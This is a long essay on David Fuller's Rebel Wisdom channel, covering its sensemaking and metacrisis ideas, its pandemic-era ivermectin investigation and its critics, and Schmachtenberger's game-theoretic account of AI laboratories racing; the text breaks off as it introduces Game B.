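# David Fuller's Rebel Wisdom conversations on AI risk and the metacrisis

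## David Fuller, Rebel Wisdom and the ideas behind its conversations

David Fuller is a British journalist and filmmaker. He and the writer Alexander Beiner founded Rebel Wisdom, a media company that published long interviews and documentaries from 2018 until autumn 2022. Its guests included Daniel Schmachtenberger, who studies how civilizations might fail and how people might design better ones, and John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. In their conversations on the channel, both treated artificial intelligence as part of a wider crisis of civilization, which Schmachtenberger and others call the metacrisis.

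AI was seldom the main subject of a Rebel Wisdom film, and the company closed shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its guests therefore discussed AI before chatbots had a mass audience. Much of what they said was about the conditions in which people build AI, especially the competition between firms and states and the poor quality of public debate.

### From Channel 4 News to Jordan Peterson

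Fuller spent ten years as a reporter, producer and director at Channel 4 News, one of Britain's main television news programmes. Rebel Wisdom credits him as the first mainstream television journalist to cover the revival of psychedelic research, in 2008. From 2011 he made documentaries for the BBC and Channel 4, mostly for the foreign-affairs series *Unreported World*.

Accounts of why Fuller left television differ. HowTheLightGetsIn's *David Fuller*, a festival speaker's biography, traces Rebel Wisdom to a documentary he filmed in Lebanon about disabled Syrian refugees. Erik Haines, a writer quoted at length in P2P Foundation's *Rebel Wisdom*, dates the project's founding to late 2017 and its launch to 2018. He says Fuller left because he believed established journalism could not handle the cultural and philosophical questions that had become urgent since 2016. According to UnHerd (2022),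 Channel 4 froze Fuller out for making a documentary about Jordan Peterson. All three accounts may be true, though Rebel Wisdom's audience came through Peterson.

Peterson, a Canadian psychologist, was becoming famous in 2017 for his online lectures. Fuller interviewed him in Toronto that October and soon afterwards released *Truth in the Time of Chaos*, which he describes as the first full documentary about Peterson. In January 2018, the Channel 4 News presenter Cathy Newman interviewed Peterson, and the bad-tempered exchange had more than seven million views within weeks. Fuller knew both sides. In *A Glitch in the Matrix*, an essay that accompanied his second Peterson film, Fuller (2018) recalls trying to arrange a private conversation between Peterson and Newman. Peterson was keen, but Newman and the programme were not, so Fuller made the film instead to try to find out what had gone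 wrong in the interview and why.

The essay sets out Rebel Wisdom's founding ideas. Fuller held that a "liberal groupthink" had kept British broadcasters from understanding Peterson and from foreseeing Brexit and Donald Trump's election. He believed serious thought had moved to long online interviews. He placed Peterson in the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose group of commentators that opposed mainstream media and universities around 2018 and included the brothers Eric and Bret Weinstein. He also thought Britain was better placed than the United States to have the argument calmly, because it had a public broadcaster at arm's length from government and a regulator that could rule on bias. These are broad conclusions to draw from one television interview, and Fuller was not neutral about it.

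In the essay, Fuller credited these thinkers with seeing that humans' evolved tribalism becomes deadly once people hold exponential technology, whose power grows by a multiple in each period, so that both its benefits and its destructive uses grow quickly. He quoted Eric Weinstein, a mathematician and investor, as saying that humanity had unlocked the cell and the atom and could not go on playing the evolutionary game with such tools. The passage does not mention AI, but Schmachtenberger later applied the argument to it in conversation with Fuller.

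Rebel Wisdom later moved on from Peterson. In *A Story to Bind Us*, Beiner proposed an "Intellectual Deep Web" and complained that no single story was now strong enough to hold people together. The channel's interest shifted from who was right in the culture war to how anybody could tell. The personal break came last, when Fuller (2022) wrote in *What Happened to Jordan Peterson?* that Peterson had become "more and more the caricature" that his worst press had always made of him.

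### Films, memberships and courses

At its height the channel had more than 200,000 YouTube subscribers, according to Freedom Pact's *Rebel Wisdom Host on The Battle Between Alternative and Legacy Media*, the notes to a podcast interview with Fuller. Rebel Wisdom also released many of the films as audio on a podcast feed, which had 214 episodes when it ended. The conversations commonly lasted about an hour and sometimes close to three.

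The conversations covered a wide range of subjects. The feed's last 23 entries, dated 29 March to 28 September 2022, include discussions of the war in Ukraine, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the making of *Blackadder*, the occult, the pandemic, and whether the channel featured too few women. Only one of the 23 descriptions mentions artificial intelligence by name, as a chapter in a film with Schmachtenberger that runs for two and three-quarter hours. Rebel Wisdom's work on AI is a small part of a much larger body of work on culture, psychology and religion.

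Fuller and Beiner built a business around the films. Rebel Wisdom's *Become a member* offered membership at $5 or $25 a month through Patreon, a service for paying creators directly. The $5 level included a monthly question session with the founders, members' films and early access to recordings. The $25 level added near-weekly calls with well-known guests, a discount on courses, and the "Wisdom Gym", where teachers such as the physician Gabor Maté led practice sessions. Rebel Wisdom also held festivals online and in London.

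The flagship course was Sensemaking 101, an eight-week course hosted by Fuller and Beiner. Other Life, a podcast that interviewed Fuller just before one of the runs, listed Schmachtenberger and Vervaeke among the guest teachers. On a page selling the course, Rebel Wisdom reported over 1,000 alumni and an average rating of nine out of ten by early 2022. The rating measures how much people liked the course, not whether they judged evidence any better afterwards. In June 2022, Rebel Wisdom charged £295 ($360) for a five-week course on embodiment and flow, with Vervaeke among the teachers. Another of its courses, on "hidden ways of knowing", cost £395 ($550).

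So Fuller, who had criticised American news for letting market forces corrupt its search for truth, was now running a media business that depended on the viewers of its films for at least part of its funding.

### A scene that interviewed itself

The courses and calls repeatedly put the same few people in front of the same public, which separate interviews could not do. Schmachtenberger and Vervaeke taught. Jordan Hall, an entrepreneur who had turned his attention to governance and community, and Jamie Wheal, who writes on peak experience, took members' questions. Peter Limberg, known for an essay that mapped the "memetic tribes" of the culture war, ran The Stoa, a related venue for online talks and group discussions. Jim Rutt, a former head of the Santa Fe Institute, had his own podcast and appeared on Rebel Wisdom as a guest.

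*The Sense-Making Web*, a post written for the online rationalist community around the site LessWrong, gives a good account of how such a scene sustains itself. Hosts appear on one another's shows because each appearance widens their audience. A guest who is popular on one show is a safe booking for the next, so the same ideas soon spread across the shows. Guests who want to be invited back also have a reason to be nice.

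The post presents that last point as a strength, since it keeps conversation civil and lets people explore an idea at length. But hosts who need one another's goodwill are also less likely to discover that a favourite guest is wrong. Some of Rebel Wisdom's sharper exchanges came when Fuller invited outside critics, such as the anthropologist Chris Kavanagh in March 2022.

By the same account, these people believed that the world faced some kind of crisis, that meditation and similar practices gave insight needed to get through it, and that intelligence should move from central authorities to networks. They also distrusted "cancel culture". Rationalists trained themselves in logic, decision theory and the study of bias, while sensemakers gave more time to introspection and to exercises such as circling, in which a group attends closely to what its members feel in one another's company. Several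 LessWrong readers were unconvinced. One objected that the post had not defined the scene "even vaguely", and another found it odd to praise an online network for its grasp of local community.

Joe Lightfoot, a member of the scene, gave it a name that stuck. *The Liminal Web* (Lightfoot, 2021) describes an "international constellation of thinkers and theorists" without hard edges, which he seemed to have joined by accident. "Liminal" means standing at a threshold, and Second Renaissance explains that Lightfoot chose the word because he saw everyone involved as trying to create a new culture. A later essay about the technology behind the scene, also called *The Liminal Web*, dates the scene's emergence to between 2015 and 2020 and lists Rebel Wisdom, The Stoa, the Jim Rutt Show and the podcast Emerge among its centres. Good video calling and then the lockdowns of 2020 helped it grow. Limberg,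 Lightfoot and others eventually held a death ritual for the liminal web, partly because they were uneasy about belonging to anything so definite.

### Sensemaking, the meaning crisis and the metacrisis

Three terms recur throughout the conversations, and the guests did not always stop to explain them.

*Sensemaking* is working out, alone or with others, what is true and what matters well enough to act on it. Suppose a town has to decide whether its river is safe to swim in. The factory upstream has one set of measurements and a campaign group has another, and each side's supporters share only their own. The town may have plenty of data and still fail at sensemaking, because nobody can settle whose figures to trust. EBSCO's *Sensemaking* traces the word to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and to Karl Weick, who popularized it in the study of organizations, where it covers how leaders orient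 themselves in a crisis. Rebel Wisdom's guests extended it to society as a whole.

The *meaning crisis* is Vervaeke's name for a widespread loss of the practices and worldviews that once gave people wisdom and purpose. Somebody who stops believing in the religion of her childhood, for example, loses doctrines she may not miss. She also loses a weekly gathering, a habit of examining her conduct, and older people whose job was to advise her, and no single institution offers her all of these again. Rebel Wisdom tied this to sensemaking, arguing that "what is meaningful is connected to what is real". On this view, people who cannot agree on what is real will struggle to find anything worth doing together.

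The *metacrisis* is the claim that separate global crises share underlying causes and cannot be solved one at a time. Climate change and AI, for example, both involve multipolar traps, in which each competitor gains by an action that leaves all of them worse off when all take it. A country that cuts its emissions alone bears the cost while its rivals keep burning cheap fuel, and an AI company that slows down to test its systems risks losing its market to one that does not. Schmachtenberger argues that these traps, along with perverse economic incentives, are "generator functions" that keep producing new dangers for as long as they stay in place.

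The definition makes two claims, and the second is much stronger, because problems can share a cause and still be solved separately. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without much changing the competition between firms and nations. A defender of the metacrisis idea has to show that newer dangers, including AI, are harder to solve separately than ozone depletion was.

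The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis* traces the history of the word. In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the limits of economic growth, wrote of a "meta-system of problems" that no one could break into parts. In 2011 the economists David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on the way modern societies organize innovation, and they seem to have been the first to use "metacrisis" in roughly its present sense. A 2015 anthology on integral theory and critical realism, two attempts at a very general theory of human knowledge and society, reintroduced the word. A year later the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst wrote, apparently without any link to the anthology, of a "meta-crisis of liberalism". Schmachtenberger took the term from the integral circle, through his colleague Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, and combined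 it with game theory and the rationalists' worries about extinction.

*Polycrisis* is the more common term and has a more modest meaning, which is that several crises are happening at once and making one another worse, as when a war drives up the price of grain and brings down a government on another continent. *Metacrisis* implies that something underlies these crises, though its proponents disagree about what. The 2015 anthology added an inner side, which includes how people interpret the world, what they believe and what they value. Stein went furthest in this direction and described four connected crises, of meaning, sensemaking, capability and legitimacy, all rooted in a failure to pass culture from one generation to the next. Schmachtenberger puts more weight on outer structures. He argues that a company that becomes wise and careful will still lose to a reckless one if the market rewards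 speed.

Some later writers have tried to include every cause, inner and outer, in the metacrisis, and The Wider Angle reasonably doubts whether the result still differs from a polycrisis. The term "metacrisis" is useful when a speaker names the common cause and explains how it works, as Schmachtenberger at least does. He disagrees with Vervaeke and others who would begin from the inner side. This matters directly for AI because the answer determines whether to start with the rules of competition or with the people who compete.

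### The closing and afterwards

The Rebel Wisdom feed ends on 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. Rebel Wisdom's farewell festival, the Last Campfire, was scheduled for 5 November in London, with Schmachtenberger on the bill. When Other Life interviewed Fuller again, the show notes called Rebel Wisdom "now retired". In the interview, he argued that "heterodoxy", or dissent from respectable opinion, had exhausted itself. He also discussed audience capture, in which a creator's views drift towards what the audience rewards. In December 2022 he appeared in New Gurus, the journalist Helen Lewis's BBC radio series on online gurus. The notes to its episode *Gazing into the Abyss* (2022) describe him wondering where it had all gone wrong.

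Beiner carried on with much of the teaching. He published a book on psychedelics, *The Bigger Picture*, in 2023, and his course in What Is Emerging's *New Ways of Knowing* extends Sensemaking 101, with Vervaeke and Rutt again among the teachers. Fuller has left much less of a public record. His profile on the newsletter service Substack describes him as a maker of documentaries for Channel 4, the BBC and others, but Reletter's *David Fuller* lists only one issue of his newsletter, about four years old and titled "Coming soon".

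## The War on Sensemaking films and the test of the pandemic

In its best-known series, Rebel Wisdom tried to explain why people were finding it so hard to agree on facts and how that might harm them. The first film, *The War on Sensemaking*, came out on 19 August 2019 and drew more than 125,000 views in a month. Four more followed by the end of 2020. Schmachtenberger was the guest in four of the five films, and Jamie Wheal in the other. In the summer of 2021, Fuller had to apply the series' argument to two of his friends.

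### Why good information is scarce

Schmachtenberger begins by arguing that people who misread their situation choose badly, and that their mistakes do more damage as populations grow and technology gives each person more power. In *War on Sensemaking* he compares humanity to someone "running increasingly fast through the woods increasingly blind".

He then asks whether a piece of information is truthful, true and representative. A truthful statement matches what the speaker believes, and a true one matches the world. A representative one also gives a fair picture of the whole, which is harder to check. His example is medicine. A company can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, so it pays for large trials of synthetic drugs, while hardly anybody pays for them for herbs. Even if every published trial is honest and accurate, a doctor who reads them all will still have a distorted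 idea of which remedies work.

Schmachtenberger says that anyone who gains from what another person believes has a reason to distort information, as a poker player does by bluffing. In his examples, a laboratory keeps quiet about a breakthrough in cancer research because its funders want a patent, and two intelligence agencies on the same side mislead each other because they are competing for the same budget. Even a kind endorsement of a friend's bad book adds a little to what he calls the pollution of the "information ecology", the whole supply of information people draw on. He blames rivalry in general and adds that communist and fascist states produced disinformation too.

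Honesty alone would not solve the problem, because some questions are hard to answer. For example, when regulators ban a pesticide after years of use, the newer one that replaces it looks safer partly because its harms have had less time to show.

Online platforms make this worse. Schmachtenberger argues that ideas survive by spreading, whether or not they are true, and that platforms speed up this selection. Facebook can record what a user clicks and where the mouse pauses, and use this to choose what to show next. Borrowing from Tristan Harris, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, Schmachtenberger compares the user to someone unknowingly playing chess against a machine that can beat Garry Kasparov. The company only wants users to spend more time on the site, but the short, sensational items that hold their attention also worsen their concentration and make their opinions more rigid.

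The film therefore presents AI first as a tool for winning attention and later as a danger that a confused society has to judge. Some people expect AI to solve many problems fairly safely, and others expect it to kill everyone. Schmachtenberger thinks almost nobody could honestly claim to know which side is right, yet developers still race to be first to market. He compares this with the question of how much radiation escaped from the Fukushima nuclear plant, which should be much easier to answer. Anyone could in principle measure it with a Geiger counter, but in practice people rely on the Japanese government, the plant's owner or a website that makes money from alarm. If they cannot agree on the radiation, they have little hope of agreeing on what a new technology will do.

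His long-term remedy is a world without win-lose competition. For now, he asks viewers to form small circles of people who promise not to lie to each other or hold things back. This may well improve the lives of those who try it, but it doesn't change Facebook's incentives.

Conversational Leadership's *What can we trust?*, a sympathetic commentary on the film, objects to his talk of "memes", units of culture that compete and evolve as genes do. It calls this pseudoscience and recommends taking the word to mean "idea or belief". His argument still holds with that change, because a catchy falsehood can spread further than a dull truth whether or not the theory of memes is right.

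Schmachtenberger's treatment of experts is a bigger weakness. He reports that about half the articles in leading medical journals prove mostly inaccurate within five years, which he likens to a coin toss. He also says that most fervent believers in climate change took their view from authorities, much as a religious fundamentalist does. But he accepts that no single brain can hold the complexity of the world's problems, so everyone must take most of their beliefs from others and needs to decide whom to trust. Medical journals may still be a better guide than a podcast that points out their errors, even if those errors are common. By the chapter timings in the commentary, he talks for more than 80 minutes before he reaches "what can we do".

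### What the sequels added

The first sequel, Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking II*, came about because Schmachtenberger had been reading viewers' comments on the first film. In it, he describes people using his account of broken information to accuse the other side of spreading fake news. He replies that people can turn any true idea into a weapon, using it to advance an agenda in a way that distorts the picture and does harm. Optimists, for example, say that far fewer people live on less than $1.50 a day than in 1850. He grants that this may be true, but many people in 1850 built their own cabins and grew their own food, so their income in dollars is a poor measure of how they lived.

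He applied the same test to his own circle. "Rule omega", a practice he had discussed with Wheal and Jordan Hall, means assuming that the other person is trying to say something meaningful and helping to draw it out. Members of online groups soon began citing the rule to demand that others hear them out. Schmachtenberger answered that this courtesy is voluntary, so nobody can demand it. He also worried that Game B, the proposed civilization without win-lose competition, would attract people who wanted the prestige of belonging.

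He advised viewers to read their political opponents, telling those on the left to follow the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and the Heritage Foundation, and those on the right to read Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida before dismissing postmodernism. He thought people show their sincerity by being willing to lose support from their own side. Fuller agreed, saying he had often thought it "really impossible" to aim at truth without being prepared to disagree with one's own group.

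Wheal was the guest for the next film, *The Infinite Game*, in 2020. The phrase comes from James Carse, a scholar of religion, who used it for a game people play to keep the game going rather than to win. The title fits the series, which attributes most lies to the desire to win.

Schmachtenberger returned after Covid had arrived, in Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking 4*. He considered misinformation, conspiracy theories and government narratives together, and asked which of them anybody could trust. Governments deserved scrutiny because they made mistakes and sometimes hid them, but considering all three together risks leading viewers to decide they are equally unreliable.

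The last film shifted its focus from the individual to the state. The chapter headings in Conversational Leadership's *The War on Sensemaking V* run from "cascading breakdown" through "trading epistemology for tribalism" to the failure of democracy. On this view, citizens who choose their facts by loyalty cannot govern themselves, let alone control dangerous technologies. Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking V* also launched the Consilience Project, which Schmachtenberger founded with Zak Stein and others. "Consilience" means that evidence from independent lines of inquiry agrees. Earlier in the series, Schmachtenberger had mostly asked viewers to change their own habits, but now he asked them to help build an organization. Rebel Wisdom introduced it as a project "designed to fix" society's sensemaking, a very ambitious goal for one organization.

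### From audiences to creators

Fuller interviewed Harris twice, in July 2020 and September 2022. The first interview focused on what algorithms do to audiences, a problem Schmachtenberger had described using a chess comparison borrowed from Harris. The documentary *The Social Dilemma* then made Harris's warnings famous. By the second interview, Fuller thought people had heard plenty about harm to users but too little about harm to the people who make the videos. That conversation, which Rebel Wisdom titled "How Social Media Warps Creators", was mainly about audience capture.

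This process can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a podcaster makes ten careful episodes and an eleventh in which a guest accuses a drug company of hiding deaths. The eleventh gets five times the usual audience. The podcaster invites a similar guest, partly because so many listeners have asked for one, and some of the new subscribers start paying. Listeners who disliked the change leave, so the comments become more approving. A year later the podcaster sincerely believes that the drug company is the most important story of our time, and a correction would mean telling paying supporters that they were wrong.

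In Schmachtenberger's account, the company manipulates and the user is the victim. This adds the creator, who is partly both. Independent broadcasters had left institutions because they thought editors and colleagues enforced groupthink, but an audience can enforce it too, and the broadcasters no longer had an editor to send back a weak story.

### The Dark Horse investigation

At first, the pandemic seemed to support Rebel Wisdom's worldview. In June 2021 it released a film on the theory that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Many large news outlets had recently begun to treat the theory as a real possibility rather than a fringe conspiracy theory. Rebel Wisdom presented this as evidence of the value of "decentralised collective intelligence", meaning amateurs and outsiders who pool what they find. In November it hosted a debate of nearly two hours between Yuri Deigin, who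 supported the theory, and Stuart Neil, a virologist who doubted it. US intelligence agencies were also divided over the virus's origin.

Bret Weinstein, an original member of the Intellectual Dark Web, and his wife Heather Heying are evolutionary biologists who host the DarkHorse podcast. In 2021 they and their guests promoted ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, to prevent and treat Covid, and claimed that the Covid vaccines were dangerous. According to Arc Digital's *Bret Weinstein's Covid Agenda*, Weinstein announced on 28 June that YouTube had stopped both DarkHorse channels from earning money, "wiping out more than half our family income". He took this to mean that he should drop the science and "stick to the narrative".

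The case for ivermectin resembled Schmachtenberger's example of the herbs. The drug is old and cheap, so no company stood to make much by testing it against Covid. In the newsletter Natural Selections, Weinstein and Heying denied that they automatically opposed vaccines or supported ivermectin. They said they wanted to use every sufficiently safe tool against the virus, "whether it is profitable or not". The lack of profit is a fair reason to demand proper trials, but it isn't evidence that the drug works. The large randomized trials reported in 2022 found no significant benefit.

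Fuller did not have those results when he began. In July 2021 he released a film contrasting the views of Tess Lawrie, a leading advocate of ivermectin, with those of the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who had been examining the data, and the emergency doctor Graham Walker. He published a briefing document on the evidence with it. Three days later, Rebel Wisdom released an interview with Weinstein's brother Eric. According to its summary, Eric spoke of his concerns about the dispute and of a lack of effective leadership in the pandemic.

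The main investigation followed in August and also covered the vaccine claims. Fuller wrote an article for the magazine *Areo*, made a 46-minute film, and published a much longer review of the science. He publicly criticized Weinstein and Heying's handling of the subject. He said the work had not been easy because they were "former interviewees and friends", and he recorded a conversation with *Areo*'s editor, Iona Italia, about the difficulty of criticizing people one knows. The podcast episode *Vaccine Hesitancy and the Ivermectin Controversy* also covered the responsibilities of independent media.

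His last instalment, on 31 August, came with an interview with Eric Osgood, a doctor who had belonged to the Front Line COVID-19 Critical Care Alliance, the main group campaigning for ivermectin. Osgood was now alarmed by how close the group had come to anti-vaccine activists. This was useful, old-fashioned reporting, in which a journalist finds an insider and checks what happened. The skills Fuller had learned at Channel 4 probably helped him more here than any theory of information ecology.

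The investigation does not seem to have changed its subjects' minds. A month later, Why Evolution Is True's *Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying go unvaccinated for Covid* (2021) relayed a report in the Portland newspaper *Willamette Week* that the couple remained unvaccinated and were taking ivermectin. Fuller's article also angered Scott McLachlan, who cited him in a guest essay for the newsletter *Where are the numbers?* as an example of "unqualified 'journalists'" trying to silence research that challenged the official line. McLachlan used one of the scene's own habits against Fuller by treating criticism as a sign of the critic's motives.

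Other critics of Weinstein reached similar conclusions. Science-Based Medicine, a site run by doctors and scientists, accused him of misrepresenting meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and can mislead badly if some of those studies are poor. I Don't Speak German (2021), a left-wing podcast, listed six Rebel Wisdom films among its references for an episode on the affair.

Audience capture may partly explain Weinstein's case. His audience rewarded him, but he carried on even though YouTube's penalties cost him a good deal of money. He may simply have believed what he was saying, and he could read each penalty as further proof of suppression. Audience capture is better at explaining why a creator might find it hard to change his position than why he adopted it.

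### What the critics said

The anthropologist Chris Kavanagh hosts *Decoding the Gurus* with the psychologist Matt Browne. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he described the modern guru as a charismatic figure who offers insights, "sometimes entire worldviews", on a wide range of topics. The podcast devoted an episode, "Sensemaking Cubed", to Schmachtenberger, Wheal and Hall. According to Rebel Wisdom, the three men's conversation had been its most popular members-only film.

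The description fits Schmachtenberger uncomfortably well. Across the first two *War on Sensemaking* films he speaks about drug trials, coral reefs, the history of hell, personality disorders and AI, with no specialist in any of them present to correct him. He does warn viewers in the second film that he does not think himself an expert on any of its topics, and that he would be surprised to hold the same views in five years. But such a warning is easy to give, and it can even make him more persuasive, because listeners take humility for a sign of care.

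Fuller responded by inviting the critics to talk. Wheal took up *Decoding the Gurus*' standing offer of a right of reply, and in March 2022 Fuller questioned Kavanagh for an hour and forty minutes. He raised many people's complaints about the podcast, especially over what counts as good and bad faith, and also published a long written analysis. To his credit, he accepted that the scene needed criticism, though by then the channel was four years old.

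Kavanagh had mocked the blogger Scott Alexander for writing 25,000 words on ivermectin. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander admitted that this might not have been the best use of his time, but said he would accept the criticism from anyone except Kavanagh, who had spent years on the same sort of material. Fuller's investigation was open to the same mockery. But a long investigation can be worthwhile even if it confirms what most doctors already thought, because some readers no longer trust doctors on the question.

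A more serious charge is that Rebel Wisdom had helped to put those readers in that state. Schmachtenberger opens the first film by telling viewers that the news is mostly propaganda and that he cannot trust science either without looking into its methods and funding. Rebel Wisdom declared on its website that "we can no longer trust the traditional media to make sense of the world". Someone who believed this in 2019 would have found it hard in 2021 to see why a health agency deserved more trust than DarkHorse. The channel had also given Weinstein a platform and a reputation for courage.

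Fuller's reply came mostly in his later work. In September 2021 he talked for two hours with the podcaster Chris Williamson about what Rebel Wisdom called the "ethical dilemmas" of hosting guests from very different backgrounds. In January 2022 he released a film of more than two hours about the "religiosity" of both sides in the pandemic. It included an emergency doctor's assessment of the claims of Robert Malone, a prominent critic of the vaccines, and a chapter on the difference between "responsible heterodoxy" and conspiracy thinking. Fuller could also point to the opposite criticism from the writer Daniel Pinchbeck, who thought the channel did not take conspiracy theories seriously enough. That criticism shows Fuller had kept some distance from those theories, but it does not answer the charge about 2019, when his guests were teaching people to be suspicious faster than they were teaching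 them how to limit their suspicion.

Viewers also noticed that Rebel Wisdom featured many more men than women. All the guests in the *War on Sensemaking* series were men. Fuller acknowledged the imbalance in September 2022, when he introduced a conversation with Schuyler Brown and Samantha Sweetwater. He said the founders had regularly asked themselves about it, and he wondered whether the dialogue was missing a more "feminine" contribution. This rather changes the subject, because a woman who studies game theory or virology has no particular feminine wisdom to offer, and the channel could have invited more of them. The conversation appeared only 16 days before the podcast feed ended.

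A 2020 study listed the channel as far right. That label is hard to reconcile with the channel's advice to conservatives, in its films, to read Foucault, or with Beiner's documentary on whether commerce was spoiling psychedelics. But Rebel Wisdom gave plenty of time to opponents of progressive politics, including Peterson, and anyone who sorted channels by the people they featured might have classified it as far right.

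### Why Fuller and Beiner stopped

By 2022 Fuller had lost much of his faith in the Intellectual Dark Web, the world that had made his channel popular. In April he appeared on The Unspeakable, the American writer Meghan Daum's podcast, whose notes describe him as "somewhat disenchanted" with it. The two asked whether heterodoxy was becoming a "homodoxy", with its own compulsory opinions. The previous December, on Rebel Wisdom, they had discussed what happens when being an honest broker threatens a broadcaster's brand.

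Covid had made that problem much harder to avoid. In a three-hour conversation with the doctor and podcaster Zubin Damania, released in July 2022, one chapter is titled "The pandemic was a stress test that we failed". Other chapters deal with public intellectuals "going off the rails" and with audience capture as a consequence of working outside institutions. When Fuller later explained to Other Life why he and Beiner had shut Rebel Wisdom, the discussion again covered audience capture, along with the "deep-reaching effects" of Covid on public intellectual life and whether Peterson and Eric Weinstein, whose ideas had filled Fuller's early films, had "lost the plot".

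## In Search of the Third Attractor: AI, arms races and Game B

In August 2022, six weeks before its podcast feed ended, Rebel Wisdom released *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a two-part interview with Schmachtenberger lasting four and a half hours. The earlier films were about why people could not agree on what was true. Here, Schmachtenberger discussed where a civilization so divided was heading, and asked whether it could avoid catastrophe by solving a small number of key problems.

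### Breakdown or control

An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Schmachtenberger argues that civilization is moving towards one of two attractors. The first is chaotic breakdown, through war, ecological collapse or a technology that people can no longer control. The second is authoritarian control, which governments might build to prevent the first.

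Exponential technology drives both. Suppose the number of people able to engineer viruses doubles every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years. This helps vaccine researchers, but it also helps anyone who wants to start a pandemic, and soon there are too many such people for ordinary policing to stop. To stop them all, a state would have to watch nearly everyone, and a later government could use the same system against its opponents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" similarly holds that some invention may make mass destruction so easy that only very intrusive government could prevent it.

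People who try to avoid one outcome may therefore hasten the other. Fleeing "the cage" invites "the chaos," according to an essay in P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*.

A third attractor would have to avoid both. Jonah Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, sets out what Schmachtenberger thinks this requires. Firms and states would have to bear the cost of the harm they do to others, so that caution no longer put them at a disadvantage. This would have to happen without giving a central authority too much power, so large numbers of people would need to get better at making decisions together. There would also have to be realistic steps from the present to this future, or it would only be a utopia. Schmachtenberger's examples of such steps include Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy, alternative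 voting systems and the use of AI tools in collective decisions.

An early chapter of *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 2* (Schmachtenberger, 2022), headed "benevolent dictatorship doesn't work", rules out that shortcut. Later chapters cover the struggle for power, technology and ethics, and finally education.

There are many possibilities besides breakdown and tyranny. Aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft without a police state, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of chemical weapons in countries that remained democracies. Schmachtenberger has to show that the new technologies are too cheap and too widespread for this sort of regulation. That is easier to argue for engineered viruses than for the largest AI systems, which only a few companies can afford to train. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.

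### AI's place on the channel

The interview has one chapter on AI, which lasts nine and a half minutes (1:19:29 to 1:29:03 of the first part), or about 6 per cent of that part. It comes between a chapter on biotechnology and one on multipolar traps. The two chapters on multipolar traps last almost 29 minutes in total, three times as long as the one on AI.

No other episode on Rebel Wisdom's podcast feed has a chapter on AI, and none of the 214 has AI as its stated subject. The channel did cover other technology, with whole episodes in 2021 on Clubhouse (an audio chat app), Facebook's plans for a virtual-reality "metaverse", and Web3 (a proposed decentralized internet). The feed leaves out some of the YouTube films, though, and guests sometimes brought up AI while discussing something else, as Schmachtenberger did in the first *War on Sensemaking* film.

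Fuller has made no known public statement of his own on AI risk. He came closest in interviews about technology in general. In January 2020 he talked to the writer Douglas Rushkoff about how Silicon Valley went from psychedelic idealism to capturing people's attention, and in December 2021 he talked to the journalist Jamie Bartlett about technology as a challenge to democracy and almost a religion. His guests made most of the arguments in those interviews. Fuller's company also broadcast Schmachtenberger's theory, but the theory should not be attributed to Fuller for that reason.

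Drawing on Schmachtenberger's writing and many videos, Wilberg gives three main reasons why Schmachtenberger considers AI an especially serious danger. First, AI is useful in every field at once, including war, so it can make other dangers worse. Second, it can improve AI itself, which could make progress accelerate. Third, it spreads far more easily than nuclear weapons, and many more people can use it. All three help explain why a company or country might be afraid to fall behind.

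### Why two laboratories race

Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down and test their systems or race ahead. The numbers below show how well each does overall, with A's result first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does not know what B will do, but gets one point more by racing either way. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. The two directors may sincerely want to slow down, and may promise each other to do it, but each would still gain by breaking the promise.

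This is the simplest multipolar trap, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Beiner had covered such traps in October 2021 with Liv Boeree, a former poker professional. They used the name Moloch for them, after the Canaanite god that Scott Alexander had used as a symbol of destructive competition.

The lone racer's payoff might fall from 4 to 2 if a law made developers pay for the harm their systems cause, or if customers refused to buy anything untested. If B slowed, A would then get 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing. Neither laboratory would gain by racing alone, so mutual restraint would be stable.

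Mutual racing is stable too, because a laboratory that slows alone still gets 0. Which of the two happens depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is better when *p* is more than one half. With the original payoffs, racing was worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* however much A trusts B.

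Trust gets harder with more competitors. Suppose five laboratories face these new payoffs, and if one races, the rest lose the benefit of restraint. To hold back, each laboratory must think it more likely than not that all four others will do the same. If the others decide independently, it needs to be about 84 per cent confident in each of them.

Repetition can help, even with the original payoffs. Suppose the laboratories face the same choice every year, and each will race in every later year once the other has raced. A laboratory that races then gains one point now and loses two in every later year, so restraint is worthwhile as long as it values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. But if the first laboratory to build a self-improving system gains a lead that nobody can close, the race has only one round and this argument no longer applies, which is why Schmachtenberger's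 point about self-improvement is so important.

Whether competitors are bound to race therefore depends on the payoffs and on trust, and institutions can change both. Schmachtenberger worries about the institutions. An inspectorate that could reliably cut the lone racer's payoff would need access to every important laboratory in every country. That would put a lot of power in one place, though it would fall far short of watching everybody.

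### Game B

Some of Rebel Wisdom's guests wanted to go much further than changing the payoffs. They hoped for a society in which people no longer competed in this way at all.

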